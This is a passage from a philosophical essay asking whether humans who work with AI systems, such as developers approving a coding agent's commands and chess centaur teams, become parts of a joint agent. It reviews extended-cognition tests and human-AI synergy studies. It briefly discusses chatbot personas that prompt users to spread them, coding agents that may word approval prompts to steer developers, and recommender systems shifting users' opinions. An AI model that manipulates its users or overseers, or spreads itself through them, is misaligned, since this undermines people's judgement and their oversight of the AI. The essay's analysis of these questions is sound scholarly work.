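The evidence is weak, however. Lopez gathered the cases by looking for a pattern in hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other websites. This can show that such posts exist, but not how common they are among chatbot users. People who post in public are also unlikely to be typical. Most private conversations are missing, so a reader often cannot tell whether the persona suggested posting a seed or the user thought of it first. Some posts may be fiction or role play. The similar vocabulary could come from the personas copying themselves, or from many people using the same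 model, sharing an interest in mysticism and reading one another's posts.

Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't follow that the persona is an agent with users as its parts. People copy chain letters that promise luck or threaten misfortune, and the most persuasive versions become the most common. But a chain letter has no goals, and its readers are not parts of it.

### Whether these people are still their own agents

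The main reply to this view is that these people keep their own goals and can refuse. The radiologist wants a salary and may want to find tumours. The tasker can leave the Pepsi in the shop. The user who posts seeds may enjoy the attention, and can close the chat. Vasquez's glances at her phone did not serve Uber's goals. According to this reply, calling someone a "part" is a vivid way of saying that they have a bad job, and the remedy is to improve the job, with fewer diagnoses to check or a second person in the car.

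Refusing can put a person's job at risk. A radiologist who insists on reading every X-ray properly, for example, may be replaced by someone faster. But workers face the same risk in many jobs that involve no machine, and we don't usually conclude that they have stopped being agents.

A person can be an agent and also part of a larger agent. The clerk in the post room has goals and can resign, but is still part of the company. The reply therefore leaves open whether these people are parts of something larger. It does show that being a part in this sense doesn't replace a person's own agency, so calling someone a part cannot by itself excuse what they did.

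In most of these cases, the larger agent also seems to be an organisation rather than the AI system. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and stopped suppressing emergency braking. It treated both people and software as things to rearrange to meet its goals. Companies treated assembly-line workers this way long before AI. AI may set a faster pace or make more decisions that nobody can check, which would make the worker's position worse without creating a new kind of agent.

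The pyramid scheme is the best case for something new, because the AI agent may be the only one pursuing the scheme as a whole. But a human swindler can also get a dozen people to do small jobs for a fraud that none of them understands, and they don't become parts of the swindler. To show that the taskers are parts of the AI agent, one would need to find something in their relationship to it that is missing from the helpers' relationship to the swindler.

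The developer who approves commands without reading them is more clearly a part of the company than of the coding agent. The agent could migrate the database in auto mode, so only the company needs the approvals. The developer can still press "no" to the command that deletes the old address field, and if there is time to read that command, the number of other prompts is a poor excuse for not reading it.

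## How to tell a part of the agent from an outside influence

The four positions largely agree that the developer gives the coding agent instructions, answers and approvals, and gets back questions and results. They disagree about whether this exchange makes the developer part of an agent or only an outside influence on it. Needing something isn't enough to make it a part, because a coding agent also needs the power station that supplies its data centre, and nobody counts that as part of the agent.

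### The pencil and the mathematician

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, use this point against Clark's idea of the extended mind. They ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and have Clark answer that it was coupled to the mathematician. Things are coupled when they affect one another, whereas they constitute a whole when they are the parts that make it up. Adams and Aizawa call inferring constitution from coupling the coupling-constitution fallacy. For example, the nerve cells that end at a muscle release chemicals that make it contract. The nerve cells and the muscle are very closely coupled, but the nerve cells are not part of the muscle, and releasing the chemicals is not part of contracting. An approval prompt also couples the developer closely to the loop, since the command doesn't run until the developer answers, but a critic can say that the developer is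 no more a part of the loop than the nerve cells are of the muscle.

In the case of minds, Adams and Aizawa think we need a "mark of the cognitive", a theory of what makes a process thinking. They admit that psychology has no well-established one, but they propose that thinking must involve nonderived content. A white flag means surrender because people agreed that it should, so its content is derived. No community could decide by agreement what a pattern of brain activity means, because we can identify the pattern only by first inferring what the person is thinking. They add that brains process information differently from devices such as DVD players and digital cameras, which is why a brain can handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive a car, while the devices cannot.

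Machines now do all three, though they may do them on different principles from a brain. The argument therefore isn't refuted, but it has lost its best evidence. Language models also fit the proposal about content better than notebooks do. Training, rather than prior agreement, fixes what a network's internal states represent, and researchers have to discover it afterwards. But if those states have nonderived content, the model might be a second thinker working beside the developer, which the critics could accept.

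In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replies that much of the dispute comes from "crossed wires". In a passage quoted in the blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), he calls it "almost unintelligible" to ask whether a single part of a thinker is cognitive. He argues that a neuron doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 any more than a pencil does, so we should ask instead whether the pencil belongs to a system that thinks.

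This is a good answer to the joke, but it doesn't establish which systems include the pencil, so Clark needs a way to tell parts from outside influences as much as the critics do.

### Changing the part and changing the whole

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed such a test in 2007, for mechanisms in general. It relies on mutual manipulability, which means that changing the part changes the whole and changing the whole changes the part. Baumgartner and Wilutzky, in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?*, give the definition. Let Ψ be what the whole does and Φ what the candidate part does. Φ helps to constitute Ψ if and only if:

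1. Φ takes place within the space and time that Ψ occupies;
2. some possible ideal intervention on Φ changes Ψ;
3. some possible ideal intervention on Ψ changes Φ.

An intervention is ideal if it changes its target and affects the other variable only through that target. The third condition helps exclude background causes. For example, cutting the power would stop the migration, but adding French addresses to the job would not noticeably affect the power station.

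Other philosophers, including David Kaplan, have applied the test to thinking that involves more than the brain. They must set aside the first condition, because the two sides disagree about where thinking takes place. They often cite a 1995 experiment in which Dana Ballard and colleagues asked people to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen by dragging blocks from a stock. Someone who memorised a block's colour and position together would need to look from the pattern to the stock only once. For most blocks, people did so at least twice, presumably once for the colour and once for the position. When the experimenters told them to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, they became slower and less accurate. Setting the task therefore changed the eye movements, and restricting them changed how well people did the task. Kaplan concludes that the eye movements are part of the thinking.

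*Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, a short research proposal, would do something similar with people and language models. Researchers would change the model's memory, context or training and look for changes in the person's reasoning, then change the person's goals or prompts and look for changes in the model. The proposal also scores how closely the two are integrated on eight dimensions, so being part of the agent would be a matter of degree. It has no results yet.

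The hands-on developer does well on this test. If researchers distract the developer, more foreign addresses come out garbled, and if they add another country to the job, the developer plans and checks differently. The rubber-stamping developer passes if Ψ is running the commands, because the migration stops when the developer stops pressing "yes", and the developer presses "yes" more often when the migration needs more commands. But if Ψ is keeping the addresses intact, the rubber-stamping developer fails, because making the developer more or less alert changes nothing. The overnight developer fails between midnight and morning, whichever activity we choose.

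Unfortunately, the customer database also passes this test, because the records and the job each change when the other is changed. *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion* calls this kind of problem the challenge of trivial extendedness and adds a further condition to exclude such cases. Hollnagel and Woods's rule about control had the same problem with the database.

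Baumgartner and Wilutzky raise a more basic objection. Suppose the eye movements are part of matching the blocks. Telling someone to start matching makes their eyes move, but the matching doesn't cause the eye movements, because a whole doesn't cause its own parts. The instruction changes both at once, which philosophers call a fat-handed intervention. An ideal intervention is therefore impossible in exactly the cases where one thing is part of the other. Taken strictly, the test implies that nothing constitutes thinking, not even brain activity.

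If we relaxed the test to allow an intervention that changes a whole and its parts together, we would have to know whether the eye movements are parts before we could tell whether an intervention on them was allowed. The results would also be ambiguous, because two things changed by one instruction will vary together whether or not one is part of the other.

Suppose researchers distract the hands-on developer with phone calls, and twice as many addresses come out garbled. Someone who believes in the joint system will say the researchers damaged a part of it, while someone who thinks the developer is outside the agent will say the researchers weakened an outside influence. Both would have expected the same number of garbled addresses, so the result doesn't show which of them is right.

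Baumgartner and Wilutzky conclude that experiments can rule something out as a part but can never confirm that it is one. We have to choose among the remaining boundaries by their predictive strength, simplicity and similar virtues. Their argument assumes that mental processes can't be reduced to the underlying physical processes. It is less obvious that a database migration is irreducible, since it may be nothing more than the commands, checks and decisions that make it up. Even then, people would disagree about whose decisions to include.

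Kirchhoff (2017), in *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension*, defends the test by questioning the sharp line between causes and parts. He argues that when two things continuously affect each other, a cause can sometimes also be a part. This may be true of a pilot and the controls in a steep turn. His argument is harder to apply to a coding agent, which usually works for a while, then stops and waits for an answer.

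### Whether it would act differently if its actions had other effects

Another approach is to look for agents directly and see whether the developer is part of one. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule for what the system does given what it observes. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

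Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. If somebody starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, so that q = 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will choose left. It should also switch if the ice gets so bad that it usually slips the wrong way. The mouse chooses a direction *because of* where that direction leads, and this is what makes it an agent.

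To find agents in a larger system, researchers list its variables, change how some of them work, and see which policies change in response. A policy that responds marks a decision. A variable counts as a goal, rather than a means to one, if the policy still responds to changes in it after researchers cut off its effects on other variables. Linked decisions and goals belong to the same agent.

A thermostat by itself fails the test because it would carry on as before if the heater began to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape a policy that is then frozen. A coding agent's weights are frozen too, but the agent loop can still adapt within a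 conversation. If the prompt includes a warning that a command now deletes files instead of archiving them, the model will probably choose another command.

Suppose somebody changes the scaffold so that approving the next command also deletes the backup, with a note about this in the approval prompt. The hands-on developer reads the prompt and refuses, while the rubber-stamping developer presses "yes" as usual. This second developer would have refused if a colleague had phoned about the deletion, so the person is clearly an agent, but the approvals do not depend on their consequences. The overnight developer can respond before and after the run but not during it.

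The same test can reveal whether the AI system is steering the person. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to remove a recommender system's incentive to change the user's opinions by having it aim for the clicks a model of the user predicts instead of actual clicks. But developers often build such a model from past clicks. If people's opinions responded differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. The system would then still be influencing people in a goal-directed way. Similarly, if a coding agent would word its approval prompts differently for a developer who was harder to persuade, it is steering the developer and not just informing them.

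The test is less helpful for deciding whether two decision-makers form one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider a human who knows what they want and a robot that wants the same thing but has to work out what it is by watching the human. Their method assigns every decision to a single agent. They regard this as an error rather than the discovery of a hybrid agent, because the method assumes that separate agents have separate goals, and here the human and the robot share one. They seem right, since two strangers bailing out a sinking boat don't become one agent just because they both want it to float. In any case, Arbel and colleagues' point that an AI's goals are never simply a copy of its user's suggests that the test would count the developer and the coding agent as two agents.

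The method can also identify two agents within one system. In an actor-critic system, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims to choose actions for which the critic predicts high reward, and the critic aims to predict accurately, so a detailed description of the system contains two agents. A coarser description with fewer variables contains only one, and Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate.

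### What would make the pair a group agent

List and Pettit also apply their modest definition of an agent to groups. A group must have its own representations and goals and keep them reasonably consistent, which is harder than it sounds. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit explains why with the discursive dilemma, which generalises a puzzle legal scholars had found in court decisions.

Suppose the developer, the coding agent and a second AI system that reviews code vote on whether to delete the old address field. All three accept that they should delete it if and only if the backup works and the conversion script is correct.

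| | Does the backup work? | Is the script correct? | Delete the field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | No | No |
| Coding agent | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for deleting the field and then refuses to delete it. The group could avoid this by voting only on the two conditions and letting the conclusion follow, but then it would delete the field even though two of its three members oppose that. Pettit argues that any group with avowed purposes will face such conflicts and will have to reason consistently as a group, whatever its members think individually. He concludes that these groups have minds of their own.

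A member can abuse the solution by voting strategically. If the developer cares only about keeping the field, they can pretend to doubt the backup. The majority will then say that the backup doesn't work, so the field will stay and the group will have a false belief.

The hands-on developer and the coding agent don't have this problem, because the developer can overrule the coding agent at any time. That keeps their plans consistent, but it makes the pair's view the same as the developer's. They would be more like a group agent if they had a procedure that could bind them both. For example, the scaffold might block any deletion until an agreed set of tests had passed, even if the developer was impatient. The other two developers hardly deliberate with the coding agent, although both may belong to a company that is a group agent.

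People who join a group agent are still agents themselves. The dilemma arises because each member has their own view, and Pettit treats the people who sustain a group as persons alongside it. If the vote goes against the developer, the group has decided to delete the field, but the developer still thinks this is a mistake.

### Which boundary predicts best

List and Pettit's account depends on the more general idea that something is an agent if treating it as one lets us explain and predict its behaviour better. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance. We can predict a chess computer's moves from its physics or its design, but it is usually far easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the stance could also be used to choose an agent's boundaries. We would attribute goals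 and information to whatever lies inside each candidate boundary, and keep the boundary that gave the best predictions.

Suppose researchers secretly add a Japanese address that the script will garble but the automated tests will miss. With the hands-on developer, we predict well by treating the developer and the coding agent as a single agent that wants every address intact, so we expect one of them to fix the problem. With the rubber-stamping developer, and with the overnight developer until morning, we predict better by treating the coding agent alone as an agent that wants to pass its tests, so we expect the address to stay garbled.

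But the stance gives no reason to treat the pair as the agent rather than the hands-on developer using an instrument, since we would predict on either view that somebody will fix the address.

Another difficulty is that anything with an output can look as if it has a goal. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which we could describe as wanting 20 degrees. Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour have a mathematical version of the same problem. If every outcome is worth zero to a system, all its actions are equally good, so this "goal" fits any behaviour. We therefore need a further reason, such as simplicity, to attribute one goal and not another. "The rubber-stamping developer wants to say yes" is simple and predicts the approvals perfectly, but we can't use it to predict what the developer would do after reading a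 prompt.

### How the tests compare

| Test | Hands-on developer | Rubber-stamping developer | Overnight developer, while asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual manipulability | Passes, which doesn't prove they are a part | Passes for running commands, fails for protecting addresses | Fails |
| Causal definition | Decisions respond to their effects, but probably a separate agent | Approvals don't respond to their effects | No decisions to assess |
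| Group agency | Only if the pair's view can differ from the developer's | Not with the coding agent, perhaps with the company | Not with the coding agent, perhaps with the company |
| Intentional stance | The pair and the developer alone predict equally well | The coding agent alone predicts better | The coding agent alone predicts better |

All the tests place the sleeping developer outside whatever is running the migration at that moment, and their agreement is good evidence that this is correct. The tests differ most on the rubber-stamping developer. Mutual manipulability can count this developer as a part because it requires only that the developer and the work depend on each other, even if the developer approves everything without thinking. The causal definition and the intentional stance depend on goals, and the developer's approvals don't help the loop pursue any goal beyond letting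 it continue.

The disagreement about the hands-on developer is over what "part" means. Any explanation of how the addresses stay intact has to include the developer. But someone looking for a new agent, with its own views or goals, may find only a developer and a coding agent working well together. I think being a "part" doesn't require forming such an agent, though the term "hybrid agent" does seem to imply one.

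### Choosing the boundary to fit the question

Pluralists think we should stop looking for a single correct boundary, because the right one depends on the question we are asking. A similar case in biology is Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah with about 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from one root system. A forester counting the trunks a storm brought down should treat each as a tree, while someone studying a root disease might do better to treat the grove as one organism. A cutting from Pando planted in another state would have the same genes but no connection to the roots, so it would fall inside the genetic boundary but outside the physical one. Neither the forester nor the root specialist is mistaken, and there doesn't seem to be any hidden fact about the number of trees that would settle which count is correct.

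Abel and colleagues defend a similar view of agency in general. They argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame. The frame specifies where the system ends, which variables we use to decide whether it is the source of its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal, and what counts as adapting. To show how the system's boundary can vary, they borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick in a person's hand may or may not count as part of what acts and observes, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, an engineer can draw the boundary of a learning program around its entire neural network or only around the last few layers, and the best policy for the resulting agent may differ.

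Adaptation also depends on the frame. A program that always turns left at a red sign and right at a green one adapts in the sense that its output changes with the signs, but not in the sense that its rule changes. We have to decide which kind of change interests us.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their examples don't show that every choice is equally good, only that one has to be made. They themselves say that it makes more sense to call a bird the source of its wingbeats than to call a wall the source of its collapse when a wrecking ball hits it. Their argument is also philosophical, without a formal proof, and they admit that it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

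Modest pluralism doesn't require arbitrary choices, as the law shows. Philosophers wonder whether Captain Kirk survives when the *Enterprise*'s transporter destroys his body and rebuilds it elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues think that the physical part of this puzzle doesn't matter for AI agents. Legal deterrence requires knowing what can be deterred, so the law should tell agents apart by psychological features such as their goals. Whether the AIs are conscious doesn't matter for this purpose. The purpose narrows down where the boundary can lie, and anyone who shares it has a reason to accept that boundary.

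People may choose whatever boundary suits them. A company might count the hands-on developer as part of "the system" when it advertises how few addresses it loses, then call the developer an outside user when a customer complains about a lost one. Each description may be right for some question, but the company misleads the customer if it answers one question and lets the customer think it answered another. If the company takes credit for the errors the developer catches, it also has to count the errors the developer misses.

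Once the question is clear, the choice of boundary can't change the answer. Suppose a customer asks whether the rubber-stamping developer's approvals made the addresses any safer. The company could run the same migration on copies of the database, half with the developer and half with a script that always clicks "yes". If both groups of copies lose the same number of addresses, the approvals did not protect them, whether we call the developer a part, a principal or a bystander. Baumgartner and Wilutzky think experiments can provide this kind of negative result.

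Pluralism works less well when people disagree about which question matters. The company may want to know which boundary best explains its error rate, while a customer wants to know who wronged them. A theory of boundaries doesn't determine whose question to answer, and a company with good lawyers may get its question answered first. This is a reason to agree on the question before the migration begins, when nobody knows who will have to defend their actions.

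Drawing a wider boundary also doesn't remove the narrower ones. Even if the aspen grove Pando is one organism, each of its trunks can fall by itself in a storm. Similarly, a customer who has lost their address can complain about both the company and the developer.

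## Whether better joint performance shows that there is a joint agent

The hands-on developer and the coding agent may well lose fewer addresses together than either would alone. People often take results like this as evidence that the pair is a single agent. They call such a pair a centaur, after the teams of humans and computers that used to beat the best chess programs. The argument goes roughly like this:

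1. A human and a machine together achieve something that neither achieves alone.
2. The agent behind an achievement is whatever was able to produce it.
3. Only the pair was able to produce this one, so the pair is the agent.

Rockbach, Fuchs and Bennewitz (2025), in *An Approach to Joint Hybrid Decision Making between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*, build the argument into a definition. They count as an agent any system that can make a decision and act on it in light of the state of the world, and they measure its competence as

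c = r × P(g|S).

Here P(g|S) is the agent's average probability of reaching its goal across the situations it might face. The factor r runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the agent uses less time, energy or other resources. A human and an AI system form a "joint agent" if their competence together is greater than that of either alone. Otherwise the design is "disjoint", and one of the two may as well take full control.

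Rockbach and colleagues admit that nobody can measure c in practice for a complex task, because there are too many situations to try. Chess comes closer to allowing this measurement than most activities do. Its players have numerical ratings, and a machine can play the whole game by itself, so we can compare a human-machine pair with each of its members.

### Advanced and freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a match where each had a PC running a chess program of his choice, along with a database of several million games. Kasparov called this advanced chess. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, but this match ended 3–3. In a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, Kasparov explained that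 the programs had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The match shows that a computer can make two players more equal, but not that either human-computer pair was better than a computer alone, since no computer played alone.

A tournament in 2005 did test this. The website Playchess invited "freestyle" teams with any combination of players and computers. In Kasparov's account, teams of humans and machines dominated even the strongest computers, and the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs with three ordinary computers. Kasparov credited their success to skill at "coaching" the computers to look deeply into the right positions, and concluded that a better process could make up for weaker players and weaker machines. This is a lot to conclude from one tournament, but the result suggests that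 the humans contributed something other than skill at chess.

According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), the human's usual job in a human-computer chess team was to decide which program to trust when several gave conflicting advice. Regan, Biswas and Zhou's *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (2014) relays reports that the best teams also looked for moves that fitted their own strategies and tactical plans.

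### How good the teams' moves were

Regan and colleagues also measured how well the teams played. A chess program, or engine, scores each position in hundredths of a pawn. If a player chooses a move that scores lower than the engine's highest-scoring move, the difference counts as the player's error. A statistical model then estimates the rating of a player who would typically make such choices in such positions. A player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game, with a draw worth half a point.

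They used the engine Rybka 3 to analyse the finals of three freestyle tournaments from 2007–08, games between leading engines of the same period, and games from a 2013 engine tournament.

| Players | Games | Estimated rating | Range (two standard errors either way) | Rating without moves after the 60th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freestyle teams, 2007–08 | 129 | 3106 | 3078–3133 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 84 | 2985 | 2954–3016 | 3056 |
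| Engines alone, 2013 | 90 | 3083 | 3062–3105 | 3096 |

The teams led the engines of their own time by 121 rating points, so they could expect to score about 67% against those engines. But the engines' games went on much longer, and the long endings lowered the engines' rating. Without the moves after the 60th, the lead falls to 56 points, for an expected score of about 58%. The engines of 2013 had almost caught up, and Regan and colleagues conclude that the difference "does not survive to today".

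Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* made a larger comparison, with more mixed results. It covered 850 freestyle performances and 849 by engines alone from the same years. The analysis used Stockfish 4 instead of Rybka 3, which might have favoured freestyle teams because many of them had used earlier versions of Rybka. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they played the move Stockfish ranked first, but their average error was slightly higher than the engines'.

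The difference between these measures may come from how the humans played. Regan and colleagues found that freestyle games contained more forcing positions, in which only one move is good. They estimated that a player rated 3050 would choose the engine's top-ranked move 65% of the time in the freestyle positions, but only 59.5% of the time in the positions from the engines' games. Easier choices therefore probably explain some of the teams' lead in matching Stockfish.

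The forcing positions also show that the humans affected the games. Engines alone tended to play waiting moves that kept options open, while people using the same engines drove the game towards an early crisis, as people do when they play without computers. Preliminary results from a 2014 freestyle event suggested that humans still made the games more forcing but perhaps no longer made the play better. A person can therefore keep influencing what a pair does without improving its performance. If joint agency requires better performance, these teams stopped being joint agents when the engines improved, even if the people and programs worked together just as before.

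### Where correspondence chess stands now

In correspondence chess, players can take days over a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines freely. Of the forms of chess that still have a world championship, it is the closest to freestyle chess.

Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes what a person could add to the play of chess engines before the latest ones appeared. In one game, a well-known opening book and the engines of the time all favoured a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards instead found a rook move that led to a winning endgame, which was too far ahead for the engines to see. By the time he won the 32nd world championship in 2022, improving on the engines had become extremely hard. In one game of the final, he spent more than forty moves manoeuvring to make his opponent advance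 a single pawn, but ran into the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the game was drawn.

Edwards won two games in that final and drew fourteen. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that one win came from an opponent's apparent clerical error and the other was against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly every game. Leaving such cases aside, there was one ordinary win in 120 games. According to figures from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, draws rose from 26% of games in the first final, in the early 1950s, to 93% in the 30th, which ended in 2019.

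The 33rd ICCF World Championship final began in 2022. Players in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (started by Jouni, 2023) noted that the first 55 games to finish were all draws. Nine wins then appeared within a month, because one of the finalists had died. Ten players eventually shared the title. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the share of draws at around 98% in many tournaments and describes a trial, which began in November 2025, of a scoring system that gives more credit for some draws than for others.

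Draws alone don't prove that the humans contribute nothing, because perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, so two excellent teams would draw however they divided the work. But a player who can't turn any insight they still have into a win can hardly improve the result, and can still spoil it by entering the wrong move. Like the developer who approves every command without reading it, the player is needed for the game to continue but makes little difference to the quality of the moves.

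Even choosing between engines no longer requires a person. Marginal Revolution cites work at DeepMind in which a program combined up to ten chess systems, each trained for a different strategy, and switched to another when one got stuck. The combination beat DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero playing alone.

### Experiments outside chess

Chess might be unusual, so it helps to look at many tasks. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They define human augmentation as the pair doing better than the human alone, and human-AI synergy as the pair doing better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Of these two results, only synergy would support the centaur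 argument.

Hedges' g measures each difference as the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. The human-AI pairs did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever member was better alone (g = −0.23). When the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, the pairs did worse than their better member alone (g = −0.27). When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, they seemed to do better than that member (g = 0.19). This gain could have been due to chance, since it came from only 34 results, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

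Which member was stronger mattered more. When the human was better alone, the pair outperformed both members (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better alone, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In over 95% of cases, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

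Most of the AI in these experiments was not generative, and the losses may have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022–23 alone show no overall effect in either direction. The hope was that language models would produce synergy where older systems had not.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, built a set of AI agents that find new studies of generative AI, extract the results and update the analysis. By late October 2026, the analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, human-AI pairs again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35).

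The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI by itself. Without that test, a study can show that AI helps people, but not whether the people helped the AI. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed work, so it lags behind the newest models. The human checks on the AI agents' work were small. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of studies, mostly of different technology, gave strikingly similar answers.

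Averages can hide real synergy. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) found some by reanalysing data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, scored 39% alone but still raised people's scores by an estimated 16 percentage points. People improved even on questions the model could not answer by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers.

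The synergy seems to have depended on conversation. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people answered questions either alone or with the AI's advice and an explanation, but could not reply to it. People with the advice did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. This makes the other result more credible, because it shows that the method doesn't always produce a finding of synergy. But both AI models are old, and a newer one might have answered so many questions correctly that the human could add little.

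### Why the inference fails

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment with two tasks that separate performance from agency unusually well. In each task, people saw an AI system's prediction and then made their own decision. The interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy were the same in both.

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
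| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People and AI together did four percentage points worse than the AI alone at spotting fake hotel reviews, so they were not a joint agent by Rockbach and colleagues' definition. But groups often act together and still do worse than their best member would alone. A hiring committee may choose a worse candidate than its shrewdest member would have chosen, but the committee still made the hire. If the human and the AI did make up one agent, their lower score would show only that this agent was a poor judge of hotel reviews.

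On the bird task, the pair easily beat both the person and the AI, but the person may just have been using a good tool. If the person's and the AI's mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right about 1 − (0.19 × 0.27) = 95% of the time. Someone who usually knew whether to trust the AI could therefore reach 90% without the pair having any ability beyond the person's judgement and the AI's predictions. A birdwatcher with a field guide also identifies more birds than either could alone, and we don't conclude that the two form an agent.

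Comparing the two tasks weakens the centaur argument more than either result does alone. The person and the AI had the same relationship in both tasks. If they were one agent when looking at birds and two when reading reviews, then the existence of a joint agent would depend on whether they were judging pictures or reviews, which would be strange.

Whether the pair is a joint agent could also depend on how much weight is given to the person's time. Suppose r is 1 for the AI, 0.9 for the human, and 0.8 for the two together, because discussing the answer takes longer. The competences in the bird task are then 0.73, 0.729 and 0.72. The pair still classifies more birds correctly than either member, but it is no longer a joint agent because its competence is lower than either member's.

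Members can get better results together without interacting. Rockbach and colleagues mention that the simplest way to integrate a human and an AI is to have them act in parallel, with no interaction. Suppose the developer finds 70% of the garbled addresses by reading a printout, an automated test that the developer doesn't know about finds 80%, and each misses addresses independently of the other. A clerk who merges their lists will have 1 − (0.3 × 0.2) = 94% of the garbled addresses.

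Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that mixed human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either humans or AI alone, because humans and AI made different kinds of mistakes, which cancelled out. This is a good reason to ask both for a diagnosis, but combining their answers doesn't make them one agent.

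The second premise of the centaur argument is the one to give up. A person who uses a ladder to reach a high shelf does something that neither the person nor the ladder can do alone, but the person is the one who reaches the shelf. Similarly, the coding agent can't log in without the code from the developer's phone, but needing the developer doesn't make the two of them one agent. (The 2024 analysis left out tasks that one member cannot do alone, so its results don't count against the first premise in such cases.)

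A defender of centaurs could argue that a high score is not enough, and that perhaps the pair is an agent when its members improve the result by adjusting to each other, as the hands-on developer and the coding agent do when each corrects the other's errors. This is much more plausible, but then the adjustment would make the pair an agent, not the improved result, and members of a pair that performs badly can also adjust to each other. For example, two pilots who keep correcting each other may still fly worse than the better pilot would alone.

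Riedl and Weidmann's results also suggest that only the users adapted. People who were better at working out what the model knew benefited more from using it, even though they were no better at solving problems alone. The researchers found no sign that the models adapted in return. This pattern fits the idea of an agent learning to use a good, responsive instrument at least as well as it fits the idea of a joint agent. The higher success rates of expert Claude Code users can be read the same way.

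### The user's place as models improve

If Vaccaro and colleagues are right about why the stronger member matters, better models threaten the job of deciding case by case whether to accept the machine's answer. People do this well while they are better judges than the machine, but once they are worse, they tend to overrule it at the wrong times. This change happened in chess between about 2008 and 2014. A company that keeps people on after such a change to confirm decisions they can't improve turns them into reverse centaurs.

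Chess understates what a human can often contribute, because the rules define winning and the engine has complete information about the board. A coding agent may not have been told that the sales team still uses the old address field, or that some customers write their address in two scripts. The developer can improve the migration by supplying these facts, even if the model is better at every part of the programming. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) accordingly recommends asking which member has information the other lacks and when human review is necessary, rather than keeping a person "ceremonially" in the loop.

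It may also help to give the human and the AI different parts of the task. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had divided the work in advance, too few to show an effect. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results compared with both humans alone and the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in further experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. If the effect is real, the developer should perhaps spend the afternoon writing tests for foreign addresses instead of approving commands one by one.

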